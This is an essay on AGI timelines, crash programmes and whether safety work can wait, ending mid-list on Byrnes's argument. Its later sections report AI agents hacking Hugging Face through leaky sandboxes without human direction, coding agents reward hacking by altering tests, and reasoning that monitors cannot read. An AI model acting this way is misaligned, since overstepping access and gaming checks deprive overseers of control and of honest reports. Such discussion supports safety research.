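If AGI is waiting for new ideas, a government or a group of companies might fund a crash programme to find them sooner. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, had a running joke about what that would take. The New York Times dates one version to 1978, when he wrote that human-level AI might require "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects." A shorter version, often repeated, leaves out Maxwell and Faraday and adds that the Einsteins should come before the Manhattan Projects. The New York Times' *John McCarthy, Pioneer in Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 84* (2011) gives the recipe as 1.8 Einsteins and a tenth of the Manhattan Project's resources.

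A crash programme is a sudden, concentrated effort with very large funding and a single goal. It can hire engineers, build factories and try several designs at once, but this helps only once somebody knows roughly what to build. In notes from 1972 defending military funding for his laboratory, McCarthy wrote that the main problems of AI had not all been identified and that the field needed at least one stroke of genius, possibly several. He therefore put human-level AI between five and five hundred years away.

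McCarthy was no more definite 12 years later. *The State of the Art* (Johnson, 1984) quotes him as saying that perhaps "all we lack is one Einstein", but he thought it more likely that AI would resemble genetics, which took about a century to get from Mendel's peas to the structure of DNA. Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's AI laboratory with McCarthy, told Johnson that getting from one step to the next often takes a decade, but that this is less discouraging if you watch a whole garden instead of a single plant.

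### How much extra people can speed up

Minsky's garden is a good picture of work that people can do in parallel. His decade between steps is serial work, meaning steps that must follow one another. Suppose a project would take *T* years with its present staff, and a share *s* of that time is serial. If *N* times as many people divide the rest perfectly among themselves, the project takes

*T* × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) years.

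This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel processors in 1967. For a project that would otherwise take 20 years, it gives these times:

| Serial share of the work | 10 times the staff | 100 times the staff | Unlimited staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 years | 2.2 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 11 years | 10.1 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 18.2 years | 18 years | 18 years |

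If half the work must be done in sequence, adding people can at most halve the time, and the first tenfold increase in staff achieves nearly all of that reduction. Real projects gain less because large teams spend time coordinating.

Nobody knows the serial share for AGI, and looking for an idea may not count as serial work, because ten teams can look in ten places. In the model of several breakthroughs in a row, the breakthroughs must come in order, but more searchers can shorten the wait for each. With three breakthroughs averaging eight years each, the chance of all three within ten years was 13%. If a crash programme doubles the rate of discovery, the average wait falls to four years and the chance rises to about 46%. At five times the original rate, the chance is 95%.

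So money could matter a lot even if AGI needs three new ideas. But doubling the rate of discovery probably takes much more than twice as many researchers, since many will try the same things. If the rate grows only with the square root of their number, doubling the staff raises the chance from 13% to 26%, and quadrupling it raises the chance to 46%.

The model also counts the whole wait between breakthroughs as search. Some of it may be time researchers need to develop an idea and test it well enough to build on. If that takes four of the eight years and nobody can shorten it, three breakthroughs take at least 12 years, and no level of funding could produce them within ten. The case for a crash programme therefore depends heavily on how much of the wait is search.

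### Five earlier programmes

History mostly supports McCarthy's order.

| Programme | Cost in the money of the time | What people knew at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1945 | About $2 billion | Splitting a uranium nucleus releases energy and more neutrons | Working bombs in three years |
| Apollo, from 1961 | About $25 billion | The laws of motion, and how to put a rocket in orbit | People on the Moon in eight years |
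| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992 | About $400 million | No general method for making machines reason | Fast computers for running logic programs, which few people wanted |
| US war on cancer, from 1971 | More than $100 billion by 2009 | Little about what makes a cell cancerous | No general cure, but the death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991 |
| Fusion power, from the early 1950s | Tens of billions of dollars worldwide | How fusion releases energy, but not how to control the hot gas | A fusion reaction that gave out more energy than the lasers put into it in 2022, but no power station |

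A crash programme spends money to save time, and the Manhattan Project best shows what that can achieve. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* describes how the project's leaders pursued several possible approaches at once, and how they chose to save time when they had to choose between time and money. Other countries later built bombs for much less, because the project's extra spending went on getting the bomb early.

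The project also needed some new ideas. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors would start to react too soon in the simple gun-like bomb they had planned. They had to develop a different design, in which carefully shaped explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides, and they tested it successfully about a year later. So people can invent under pressure, at least when they have a good theory of what they are making and can tell quickly whether a design works. A small group of chemists and physicists in Germany and Sweden had made the whole effort possible in 1938, when they discovered that uranium nuclei split.

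Fusion is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks, because no crash programme for it lasted long. In 1980 Congress passed a law calling for a demonstration plant by the end of the century, but then cut the budget. Nobody knows how soon fusion would have worked with funding on the scale of the Apollo programme.

The war on cancer shows that generous funding can produce ideas, but not on a predictable schedule. Some of its supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. That year, a team led by Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus showed that a cancer-causing gene carried by a virus had come from a normal gene in healthy cells. This was one of the most important discoveries in cancer research, but drugs aimed at such genes reached patients only in the late 1990s. Much of the fall in cancer deaths came from people giving up smoking.

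The Fifth Generation project is the closest comparison, since it was about AI. Japan's government and electronics companies set out to build computers that could reason, translate and hold a conversation. They chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine draws the conclusions. The engineers built the machines, but ordinary chips improved so quickly that the special hardware lost its advantage, and the rules never produced general reasoning. The United States responded with its own ten-year programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 and also fell well short of machine intelligence.

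AI in the 1980s already had one of the ideas that would matter most. The standard method for training neural networks with several layers became widely known in 1986, while both programmes were running, but neither made it central to its plans. Doing so might not have helped much, given how little computing power anyone had. Still, a crash programme can fail because it backs the wrong known idea, and to an outsider this looks the same as failing because the right idea doesn't exist yet.

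The table also reflects some hindsight, since we say the physics of the bomb was known partly because the bomb worked. In 1939 Niels Bohr, a leading physicist, doubted that anyone could separate enough uranium-235 without turning a whole country into a factory.

### What AGI researchers expected money to do

In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference on AGI in Washington. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and all but four of the 21 were doing AI research. The researchers asked when AI would pass the Turing test, match a third-year primary school pupil, produce science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpass human intelligence. They then asked for the same dates assuming AGI research received $100 billion a year.

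According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), the median participant gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Assuming an extra $100 billion in funding moved predictions by only a few years, though a misprint led some participants to consider $1 billion instead, which makes the comparison less exact. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel conclude in *How long until human-level AI?* (2011) that the experts were especially sceptical of funding concentrated on a few approaches.

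The participants' reasons are more useful than their dates. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary, reports that many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. One said that AGI would need tools built with earlier tools, each of which takes time to mature whatever the budget. Several thought a large influx of money would slow the field down by turning scholars into fundraisers and administrators, and one expected it to make life harder for dissenters. Several also cited the Fifth Generation project as a warning against funding a single paradigm, and recommended modest grants to many groups with different approaches.

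Goertzel and colleagues consider this scepticism sincere because the sceptics stood to gain from the money. That is a fair point, but a researcher with an unfashionable approach could reasonably expect a $100 billion programme to fund other approaches instead.

The larger problem is that the survey's participants underestimated how far an existing idea could go with a much bigger budget. When they were asked which technical approach would succeed first, no specific one had more than a few strong supporters, and the most popular was probability theory. The approach that has gone furthest since 2009 is neural networks trained with enormous amounts of computing power, which money can buy. The participants may still be right about whatever ideas remain, but today's researchers could be making the same mistake about existing ones.

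### What a national project could buy

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI its top recommendation. Congress did not create one in the year that followed. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but the mission aims to speed up science by giving AI systems access to the Energy Department's supercomputers and data, not to build AGI.

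Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI what such a project might achieve. They imagine the US government pooling private companies' computing power and spending as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did at their peaks. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year now. NASA peaked at 0.8% during Apollo, or about $244 billion.

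Their calculation for the Apollo level goes roughly as follows:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware.
2. A dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year.
3. All the chips then work on one training run for 100 days, at 40% of their theoretical speed.
4. The run performs about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

A separate estimate, based on Nvidia's expected sales in the United States, gives 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho settle on about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest training run when they were writing. At the Manhattan Project's level of spending, the first method's estimate would halve but still be about 2,800 times GPT-4's compute.

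They think electricity would not stop the project. The chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but companies were already planning to add 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could also use its legal powers to put its own orders first.

Despite the spending, the project would reach this scale only about two years ahead of the existing trend. Berg and Ho think that merging the companies' computing power would account for about one of those years, because the largest project would then have four or five times as much computing power. They also warn that work that has to be done in sequence could reduce this lead. Developers normally test a method at several intermediate sizes before they risk a huge training run, and each test has to finish before they know what to change. A 500-fold increase in two and a half years would leave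 little time for these tests.

Reaching AGI two years early could matter enormously if current methods are enough to get there. Otherwise, the country would have a very large system that still lacks something AGI needs.

### Whether the crash programme has already begun

Private companies passed Apollo's level of spending without a national project. At the start of 2026, Amazon told investors it planned about $200 billion of capital investment that year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. These plans come to at least $490 billion, twice the Apollo-level budget and about 1.6% of US GDP. Some of this money pays for warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and buildings abroad, but AI data centres are the main reason the total is so high, and it leaves out Microsoft and many other companies. Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and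 infrastructure, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That would pay for more than three and a half years of Berg and Ho's larger programme.

AI companies already spend on the scale of a crash programme, but they aren't organised as one. They compete, keep secrets from one another and have to sell products as well as pursue AGI. Competition wastes effort when several companies make the same discovery separately. It also gives some protection against the Fifth Generation project's mistake of committing to one approach, but this protection is limited because the leading companies all train large neural networks in similar ways. A merged national project would duplicate less work but might leave even fewer people free to try other approaches.

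The share of the money that pays for new ideas is harder to estimate. AMI Labs, for example, which is developing LeCun's alternative to LLMs, has raised only about 0.2% of what those three companies planned to spend this year. The programme looks like a large engineering effort with very little basic research.

But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of the expense of a new idea in machine learning is in testing it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of the computing power OpenAI bought for research in 2024 went to experiments and other development work, and only a small part to the final training of the models it released. Reasoning training came out of this kind of work, at companies that were also scaling up as fast as they could. So the spending probably does speed up discovery, but mainly of ideas that fit the systems companies already have. A researcher who thinks neural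 networks are the wrong foundation benefits very little from it.

### AI as research labour

McCarthy assumed in his recipe that money could not produce more Einsteins. AI systems that do research could change that, because a company with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a good one. The participants in the 2009 survey expected progress to come from a few dedicated people and had no reason to consider this possibility.

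More copies would help only with the parallel part of the work. To shorten the serial part, AI has to get through each step faster or need fewer steps. Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) measured something close to the need for fewer steps in *TasteVal*, a test of how well a model chooses experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions for eight open-ended problems in AI research. The same coding agent ran the experiments in every case, so that programming skill would not affect the result. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt at each problem from a group of 24 human experts. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

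This comparison is demanding because the model had to beat the best expert on each problem. It is also direct evidence about research judgement, which many people expected to remain a human strength for longer than coding.

How much time AI saves by reducing the number of experiments depends on whether they would have run one after another or side by side. Suppose one step of research takes a year, half of it spent thinking and programming and half waiting for experiments, and AI cuts the first half to two weeks. If better choices of experiment also mean fewer have to run one after another, the waiting might fall from six months to about 2.6, and the whole step would take a little over three months. If they only mean fewer experiments run side by side, AI saves computing power, but the wait is still six months and the step takes six and a half.

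The model with three breakthroughs originally gave a 13% chance of finding all of them within ten years. If the whole wait shrinks in the same proportion, that chance rises to 86% in the faster case and 41% in the slower one.

These figures are too generous if the missing ideas are unlike the problems in *TasteVal*. Choosing good experiments for an assigned problem is a different skill from recognising that the field has been working on the wrong problem. Many of the models' ideas in METR's training-speed test, for instance, were not very original. However, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks, so long chains of thought can evidently take much less time when nobody has to wait for an experiment.

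AI research falls between mathematics and medicine in this respect. Researchers can try many ideas on small models in hours, but some effects appear only in large models, which take weeks or months to train. Tests of lasting learning may be the slowest. Finding out whether a system is still getting better at a job after six months takes six months, however good the researcher is, unless someone can build a convincing simulation of the job.

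## Whether distant general intelligence makes safety work less urgent

If AGI needs several slow breakthroughs, it may be decades away however much money companies spend. Many people conclude that safety work can wait. (Safety work means research and policy meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, above all by acting against human intentions.) But a distant date isn't enough to support that conclusion. It also assumes that:

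1. we know the date well enough to rely on it;
2. the work will take less time than we have left;
3. clear signs will warn us when to start;
4. nothing short of AGI is dangerous enough to need the work now.

Someone who trusts the warning signs can do without a reliable date, but only if the warning comes early enough to finish the work.

### Mars, turbojets and the case for waiting

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said in February 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* gives his reasons. He saw no realistic path from existing software to anything malevolent. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms, because translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and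 still translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He thought the danger might be hundreds or thousands of years away, so he didn't know how to work on it productively. He worried more about jobs, and complained that hype about evil AI was hiding that problem (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

Overpopulation develops slowly and is easy to see coming. A Martian colony of a million people that doubled every 35 years would take about 350 years to reach a billion, and every census would show the trend. Ng's comparison therefore works only if there would be similar warning before AGI.

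In June 2023, according to TechSpot, LeCun said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. He said in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering, and that nobody can do the same for superintelligent AI without a good design to work on. Once such a design exists, he expects developers to build in objectives that the system cannot violate, and he thinks choosing them will be a bit like writing laws for people. He also sees no link between intelligence and a desire for power, which he thinks evolved in social species with hierarchies. In Mogg's *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*, he says that if people realise a system isn't safe, they can choose not to build it.

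LeCun is right that engineers learn a lot from working prototypes, and that rules for an imaginary machine may not suit the real one. But the history of jets is less reassuring than he suggests. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, only nine years after 1930. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun himself is optimistic that human-level AI could arrive within 5 to 10 years. Some of the safety work also didn't require a jet engine. Two Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up in 1954 because of metal fatigue, which engineers had studied since the nineteenth century.

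TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers. Investigators could at least study each crash and improve the next aircraft. People who fear AGI think its first serious failure might leave nobody able to do that. LeCun's comparison doesn't address this fear, because it only holds if we get more than one try.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who wrote a book with Marcus, made a more detailed case in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019). He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within 50 years. In his view, nobody knew how to give computers common sense or represent the meaning of what they read and saw, and there was no good theory of learning. He gave autonomous AI less than a 1% chance of being one of our major problems within 200 years.

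Most of Davis's confidence must come from something other than the date, since 200 years is much longer than 50. Three of his reasons would apply equally if AGI arrived next year. He thinks intelligence gives a machine only limited power, because Neolithic villagers could kill a genius from 2019. He thinks engineers can fairly easily build a machine that people can turn off, unless it runs something like a power grid or its makers are malicious. And he expects a machine with common sense to know that it shouldn't commit mass murder to fetch the milk.

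Davis also said he would change his mind about timing if, for example, a program could read a simple story, or watch a film, and answer questions about it. LLMs now routinely answer questions about stories, so by his own standard the dates he gave in 2019 need revising.

### How well anyone knows the date

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, imagines astronomers discovering that an alien spaceship will land in thirty years. He argues that nobody would call this too far off to think about. The AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky reports this argument in his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He adds that people who seriously planned to wait would have a schedule showing what to start and when, and that those without one are just procrastinating.

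One reader objected to Russell's alien analogy on the grounds that nobody has seen the spaceship. The objection is fair, because Russell's aliens are certain to come and AGI may not be. But AGI could arrive much sooner than expected as well as much later. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, gives 2038 as his median for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He compares officials who pick the date they like best to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

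Sceptics often expect general intelligence to take a long time because they think LLMs are the wrong kind of system. But as Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a new paradigm could arrive within a few years. A sceptic who wants to postpone safety work needs a reason to think the chance of this is close to zero.

The timelines people call "long" have also become shorter. Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, finds that industry leaders and traditional sceptics now give dates from three to twenty years away. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years and wanted to start preparing at once. Their opponents saw no sign of it in the next 30 years and thought preparation would be a waste of time. Many self-described sceptics now give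 dates that would once have counted as a reason to start preparing.

Toner's readers replied that this shift is mostly confined to technology circles. One had recently heard a room of computational physicists laugh at the idea that AI might soon replace them. Toner's range leaves out many experts, including much of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but even that panel isn't confident that AGI is far away.

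### What a ten-year delay costs

Suppose that the chance of AGI is the same every year and that the median wait is 50 years. The chance that it arrives within *t* years is then

P = 1 − (1/2)ˣ, where *x* = *t*/50.

If safety work takes 20 years and begins now, *x* is 0.4 and there is a 24% chance that AGI arrives before the work is finished. If the work begins in ten years, it ends in year 30, *x* is 0.6 and the chance rises to 34%.

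| Median wait for AGI | AGI comes first if work begins now | AGI comes first if work begins in ten years | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 50% | 65% | 15 |
| 50 years | 24% | 34% | 10 |
| 100 years | 13% | 19% | 6 |

Delaying safety work does less harm if general intelligence is further away, but not much less. If the median time until it arrives is five times as long, the harm from delay falls by a factor of only about two and a half.

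This result depends on AGI having some chance of arriving in the early years. If AGI were certain to arrive in exactly 50 years, work that began in ten years would finish 20 years early, and the delay would do no harm. So someone who wants to wait needs to be confident that AGI won't come early, and a distant median estimate doesn't justify that confidence.

The 20 years is also an assumption. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay doubted that anyone would find a satisfactory way to give machines human values within 50 years, and thought the work would be worth starting even if AGI were a century off. LeCun's comparison with airliners, which took decades to make safe, also supports starting early. If AGI safety takes that long and AGI arrives within ten years, the work will not be finished in time. LeCun would say that engineers can do most of it as they build, starting with weak systems.

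The example leaves out what people might learn by waiting. A ten-year delay leads to an earlier finish only if it shortens the work by more than ten years. If better knowledge cut the work from 20 years to 8, people who started ten years late would finish in year 18, and the chance that AGI came first would fall to 22%. Such a speedup is possible, since researchers can now run experiments on LLMs that were impossible in 2015. But some of the knowledge that makes later work faster comes from earlier safety work, so it won't appear if everyone waits.

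Instead of funding safety work now, a donor could spend the money on malaria or invest it to fund safety work later. A fund that earned 5% a year after inflation would be 63% larger after ten years. But the extra money can't make up for a late start, because experienced researchers take years to train.

The percentages also measure only whether the work is finished, and AGI might be safe without it. If AGI arriving before the work is finished carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, the delay in the 50-year case adds about one percentage point to the total risk. That would matter enormously if the catastrophe were human extinction, but it depends on the 10%, which Davis and LeCun would put far lower. One reply to *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that an early AGI would be more dangerous than a late one, and that work aimed at early AGI does more good because fewer people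 are doing it. If so, the early years matter more than the table suggests.

### Whether there will be a warning

In a 2026 conversation, LeCun and Manyika discuss how a new idea can take 5 to 30 years to change an industry. LeCun says AGI is too hard for ten people working in secret, so it will take the whole scientific community, which has to publish its ideas to make progress. In Seoul in October, he added that no superhuman system can appear suddenly because AI improves gradually across many fields, as 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

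But a published idea gives people advance warning only if they recognise its importance. LeCun cites deep learning as an idea that took decades, and for much of that time most researchers didn't expect it to work. In the same conversation, he recalls that only 18 months after the first convincing papers, nearly every speech recognition system on mobile phones was using a neural network.

Yudkowsky argues that no sign of AGI will ever be clear enough to serve as a fire alarm. He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish.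 A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but everyone leaves because everyone knows that the others have heard it too.

Yudkowsky also argues that experts usually can't tell when a breakthrough is close, because not seeing how to do something feels the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before the brothers flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. These cases are hand-picked, and many optimistic predictions about AI have failed, but Yudkowsky doesn't claim that pessimists are always wrong.

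At one conference, leading researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers: a robot that could put away clean dishes without breaking any, and a score of 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Anything AI can't do within ten years it also can't do within two, so people who were sure about the longer period should have had examples ready.

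A reader of the essay used a die to show why waiting for AGI to get closer before starting safety work can fail. If you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1, then before each roll, even the last, you expect to need 20 more. Similarly, if the yearly chance of AGI is constant and the median wait is 50 years, it will stay at 50 years until AGI arrives. Someone who plans to start work when the median falls to 20 years will never start. The real situation is better, because researchers do learn something as AI improves, but they could still learn it too late.

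### The Riemann proof as a warning

When Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, Yudkowsky called it the one mathematical result people had named in advance, over three decades, as a warning of dangerously advanced AI (quoted by thezvi). He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI itself. He compares the proof to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the uranium isn't an immediate threat, but the same process might soon reach that level.

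Naming the problem in advance matters because it avoids a bias Yudkowsky described in 2017. The first impressive things AI does tend to be the ones that turn out to be unexpectedly easy for it. When a computer beat the world chess champion, part of what we learned was that chess didn't need general intelligence. A sceptic could have said the same if AI had solved just any famous problem, but people had singled out this one beforehand. The proof is still weaker evidence about most work, because no program can check it.

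The reaction supports Yudkowsky's earlier prediction that people wouldn't agree on a sign. Musk saw superintelligence in the proof, but LeCun and Marcus did not. The blogger Zvi, who takes the danger seriously, was only slightly shaken because earlier progress in mathematics had already changed his mind. In December 2024, Yudkowsky had already urged readers to imagine how they would feel if AI had just proved the hypothesis, and to feel that way then, since the news was predictable.

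### Harm from systems short of AGI

*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes signs of ability, such as a medal in mathematics, from a "warning shot", such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. Something close to a warning shot happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing them.

LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he says that the agents did exactly what people had asked. He blames their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, which he calls leaky and "horribly designed". He also says that many AI companies don't understand the basics of cybersecurity, and he considers such incidents entirely preventable.

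LeCun may well be right about the cause, but his explanation makes it harder to argue that only AGI is dangerous. He thinks today's systems are far from human-level intelligence, yet they broke into another company's computers. Designing a secure sandbox is safety work, and by his account a leading company had done it badly. In a half-joking 2016 post, quoted in Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), LeCun wrote that an AI takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes and ridiculously bad design". The hack was far from a takeover, but it shows that we can't count on companies to avoid bad design.

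He also said in September, at Sciences Po in Paris, that LLMs were too limited to endanger humanity, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026). A month later in Seoul, he said that outside mathematics and software development, current AI only reproduces what people already know. The software exception is a problem for his argument, because AI that is good at software development could help people hack companies or build the next AI system.

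Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also blamed OpenAI's management for the hack, but drew the opposite lesson, that companies must answer for what their systems do. Forlini reports in *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps* (2026) that an OpenAI safety researcher said there was a huge divide between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers, and wanted to close it.

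LeCun also resists new rules because the largest companies might shape them to keep out smaller competitors. He worries about this more than about extinction, according to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*. His own start-up is one of those competitors, but the concern is reasonable. It is a reason to oppose badly written rules, however distant general intelligence is, but not a reason to oppose better sandboxes.

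Someone who favors waiting can still say that the hack calls for ordinary cybersecurity and that research on AGI safety can wait. Davis held roughly this view in 2019. He gave long-term research low priority but considered cybercrime, autonomous weapons and hackers taking over connected cars urgent, and he wanted more thought about law and regulation. His position is much more defensible than the claim that all safety work can wait. But the two kinds of work overlap, since a company that can't contain today's agents is unlikely to contain more capable ones.

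### Distance and danger as separate questions

How soon AGI will come and how dangerous it will be are different questions, and people combine the answers in every possible way.

| | Thinks AI could cause a catastrophe | Thinks the fear is misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Expects human-level AI fairly soon | Dario Amodei | Yann LeCun |
| Expects a long wait | Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Andrew Ng (2015), Ernest Davis (2019) |

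Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI amounting to a country of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. LeCun hopes to build human-level AI himself within about a decade and isn't worried. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubts that AGI will come within ten years, but he argues this because he wants to reduce the risk of extinction. He thinks people working on that risk put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes soon.

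Marcus also shows that doubts about LLMs needn't lead to complacency about safety. He has long argued that they are the wrong route to AGI, yet he told the US Senate in 2023 that AI needed safety reviews before release, like those for new drugs, and an agency to monitor it. The two positions are consistent, because a system that people can't trust may do more harm if companies use it widely.

The two questions do affect each other in practice. An early AGI leaves less time to prepare, so it is probably more dangerous. A late one would leave time for slow projects, such as founding a research field, but somebody would still have to start them.

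## Which safety work is worth doing if the methods will change

Anyone starting safety work now has to choose a topic without knowing how people will build AGI. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed that much of the field should assume AGI will come from existing methods. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that can replicate human behaviour but is built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He wanted the largest focus of alignment research to be aligning such a system, which means getting it to pursue what people want. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by contrast, tended to look for results that would hold for any sufficiently capable system, whatever its design.

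### Betting on a design

Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built with existing methods, at more than 10%. He didn't claim it was probable, but he thought it was worth betting on, partly because a wrong guess wastes less effort than it seems to. Suppose each possible design needs completely different safety work, and the most likely design has a 25% chance of being the right one. Researchers who bet on it have a 75% chance of wasting their effort, so knowing the design in advance would make them at most four times as productive. He also expected any AGI to share many techniques with existing systems, which would make the loss smaller.

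Some researchers at MIRI thought nobody could make prosaic AGI safe without understanding intelligence much more deeply. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he says many algorithmic problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible, which makes him think AI safety problems are reasonably likely to be easy.

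MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* illustrates the design-independent approach with the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom maximises the probability that the cauldron is full. Once that probability is 99.9%, another bucket might raise it to 99.99%, so the broom keeps pouring even as the floor floods, because its goal covers only the cauldron. This reasoning applies to anything that maximises such a goal, however it is built.

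But it applies only to maximisers, and current AI agents mostly don't behave like them. The podcaster Liron Shapira says in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* that using Anthropic's coding agent made him give up the idea that even a request for a cup of coffee would lead an AI to "optimize the universe". The agent does the task and waits for the next one. Byrnes, a safety researcher who argues that imitation can't produce continual learning, answers that more powerful AI will have a different disposition because it will come from a different paradigm.

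Taylor et al. (2016) tried to combine the two approaches in a research agenda for MIRI. They focused on machine learning systems but wanted solutions that would still work on far more capable ones. A method fails this standard if it depends on the system not knowing something it could find out, or not thinking of a particular strategy. For example, a leaky sandbox is safe only until the system finds the leak.

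### What would carry over to a new paradigm

AI safety has already been through one large change of methods. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) predates LLMs and uses a cleaning robot as its main example. Its five problems are avoiding side effects, preventing reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend), supervising work that takes a lot of effort to check, exploring safely, and coping with situations unlike those in training. Most of these problems apply just as well to LLMs. Coding agents, for example, sometimes reward hack by altering the tests they are supposed to pass.

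Some solutions carried over too. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two video clips looked better. Developers later used the same basic technique to turn text predictors into chatbots such as ChatGPT. This is encouraging for prosaic research, although both systems were neural networks and a future change could be larger.

| Kind of work | What would probably carry over | What might not |
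|---|---|---|
| Evaluation practice | Independent testers, secure test environments, habits of reporting failures | Confidence in a result, if the system keeps learning after the test |
| Institutions and law | Regulators, liability, duties to report incidents | Rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power |
| Theory of goals | Results about any system that pursues a goal in a given way | Results whose assumptions the new system doesn't meet |
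| Interpretability tools, which examine a network's inner workings | Methods for reading and altering internal activity, if the new system is a neural network | Maps of what particular parts of an LLM do |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | The habit of checking how a system reached its answer | The monitors themselves, if the system doesn't reason in text |

Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, expects AGI to use neural networks and probably deep learning. If so, methods like the one that found a board inside the Othello network should still work in some form. Monitoring written reasoning is more fragile. LeCun's proposed systems would plan with lists of numbers that people can't read, and LLM developers could also move to reasoning without words. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord wants governments to immediately ban models whose reasoning people can't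 monitor. Such a ban might preserve this safeguard, which research alone can't protect, but lawmakers would have to decide what to do about designs that never reasoned in text.

### Byrnes on sudden progress

People who doubt that LLMs will become AGI often find the thought reassuring. Byrnes shares the doubt and draws the opposite conclusion in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). His argument runs roughly as follows:

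1. LLMs will never become AGI, but a learning algorithm more like the human brain's will.
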